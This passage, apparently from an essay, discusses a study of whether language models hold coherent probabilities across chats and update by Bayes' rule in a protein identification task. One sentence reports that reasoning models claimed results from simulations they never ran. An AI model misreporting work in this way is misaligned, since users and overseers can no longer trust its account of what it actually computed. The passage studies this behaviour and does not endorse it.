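In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same pattern with forecasts about politics, technology and films. One rule they tested is that a narrower event can't be more probable than a wider one that includes it. If a model gives a film a 20 per cent chance of scoring at least 95 on a review site and a 15 per cent chance of scoring at least 90, a bookmaker can sell it the first bet, buy the second from it and keep the difference. When the questions came in separate chats, more than half the scenarios allowed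 a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they came in one chat, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

These results don't fit the idea that a model answers every question from the same set of beliefs. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations share no lasting representation, but that a model can apply the rules of probability once it is shown its earlier answers.

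They also tested updating. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, given all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability on the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian's success. In a harder version that required simulation, reasoning models correctly identified the need to simulate but reported results from simulations they had never run. Given a tool for running code, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ran a real simulation, and its answers became almost exact.

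### Ruling out other mechanisms

Filbry's protein task comes closer than the other tests to showing how the updating happens. The models wrote out Bayes' theorem and the quantities in it, and their mistakes were mostly slips of arithmetic. Taking away the written reasoning or the code made the answers much worse, as we would expect if the models relied on those steps. The models are also unlikely to have looked up stored answers, since the researchers generated new proteins and probabilities for each world. But this is evidence about how a model solves a stated probability problem, and it doesn't show that the same model updates probabilities when it chats about novelists.

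Most of the other fits are much weaker evidence about mechanism. If Ernst and Banks's result is equally likely with stored probabilities or a look-up table, it doesn't favour either, however good the fit. Maloney and Mamassian's new combination of tasks could distinguish between them. If people had a 0.8 probability of doing well on it immediately with stored probabilities and 0.1 with a look-up table, seeing them do so would change even odds to eight to one in favour of stored probabilities.

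Predicting behaviour in similar conditions often doesn't require evidence about the mechanism that produces it. Ernst and Banks's formula will probably predict how the next group of people judges ridges, whatever goes on in their heads. The mechanism matters when conditions change, and even opening a new chat can be enough of a change. A company that tested Gemma's forecasts in one conversation would find them almost perfectly coherent. If it then asked related questions in separate conversations, it would often get answers that no single set of beliefs could produce.
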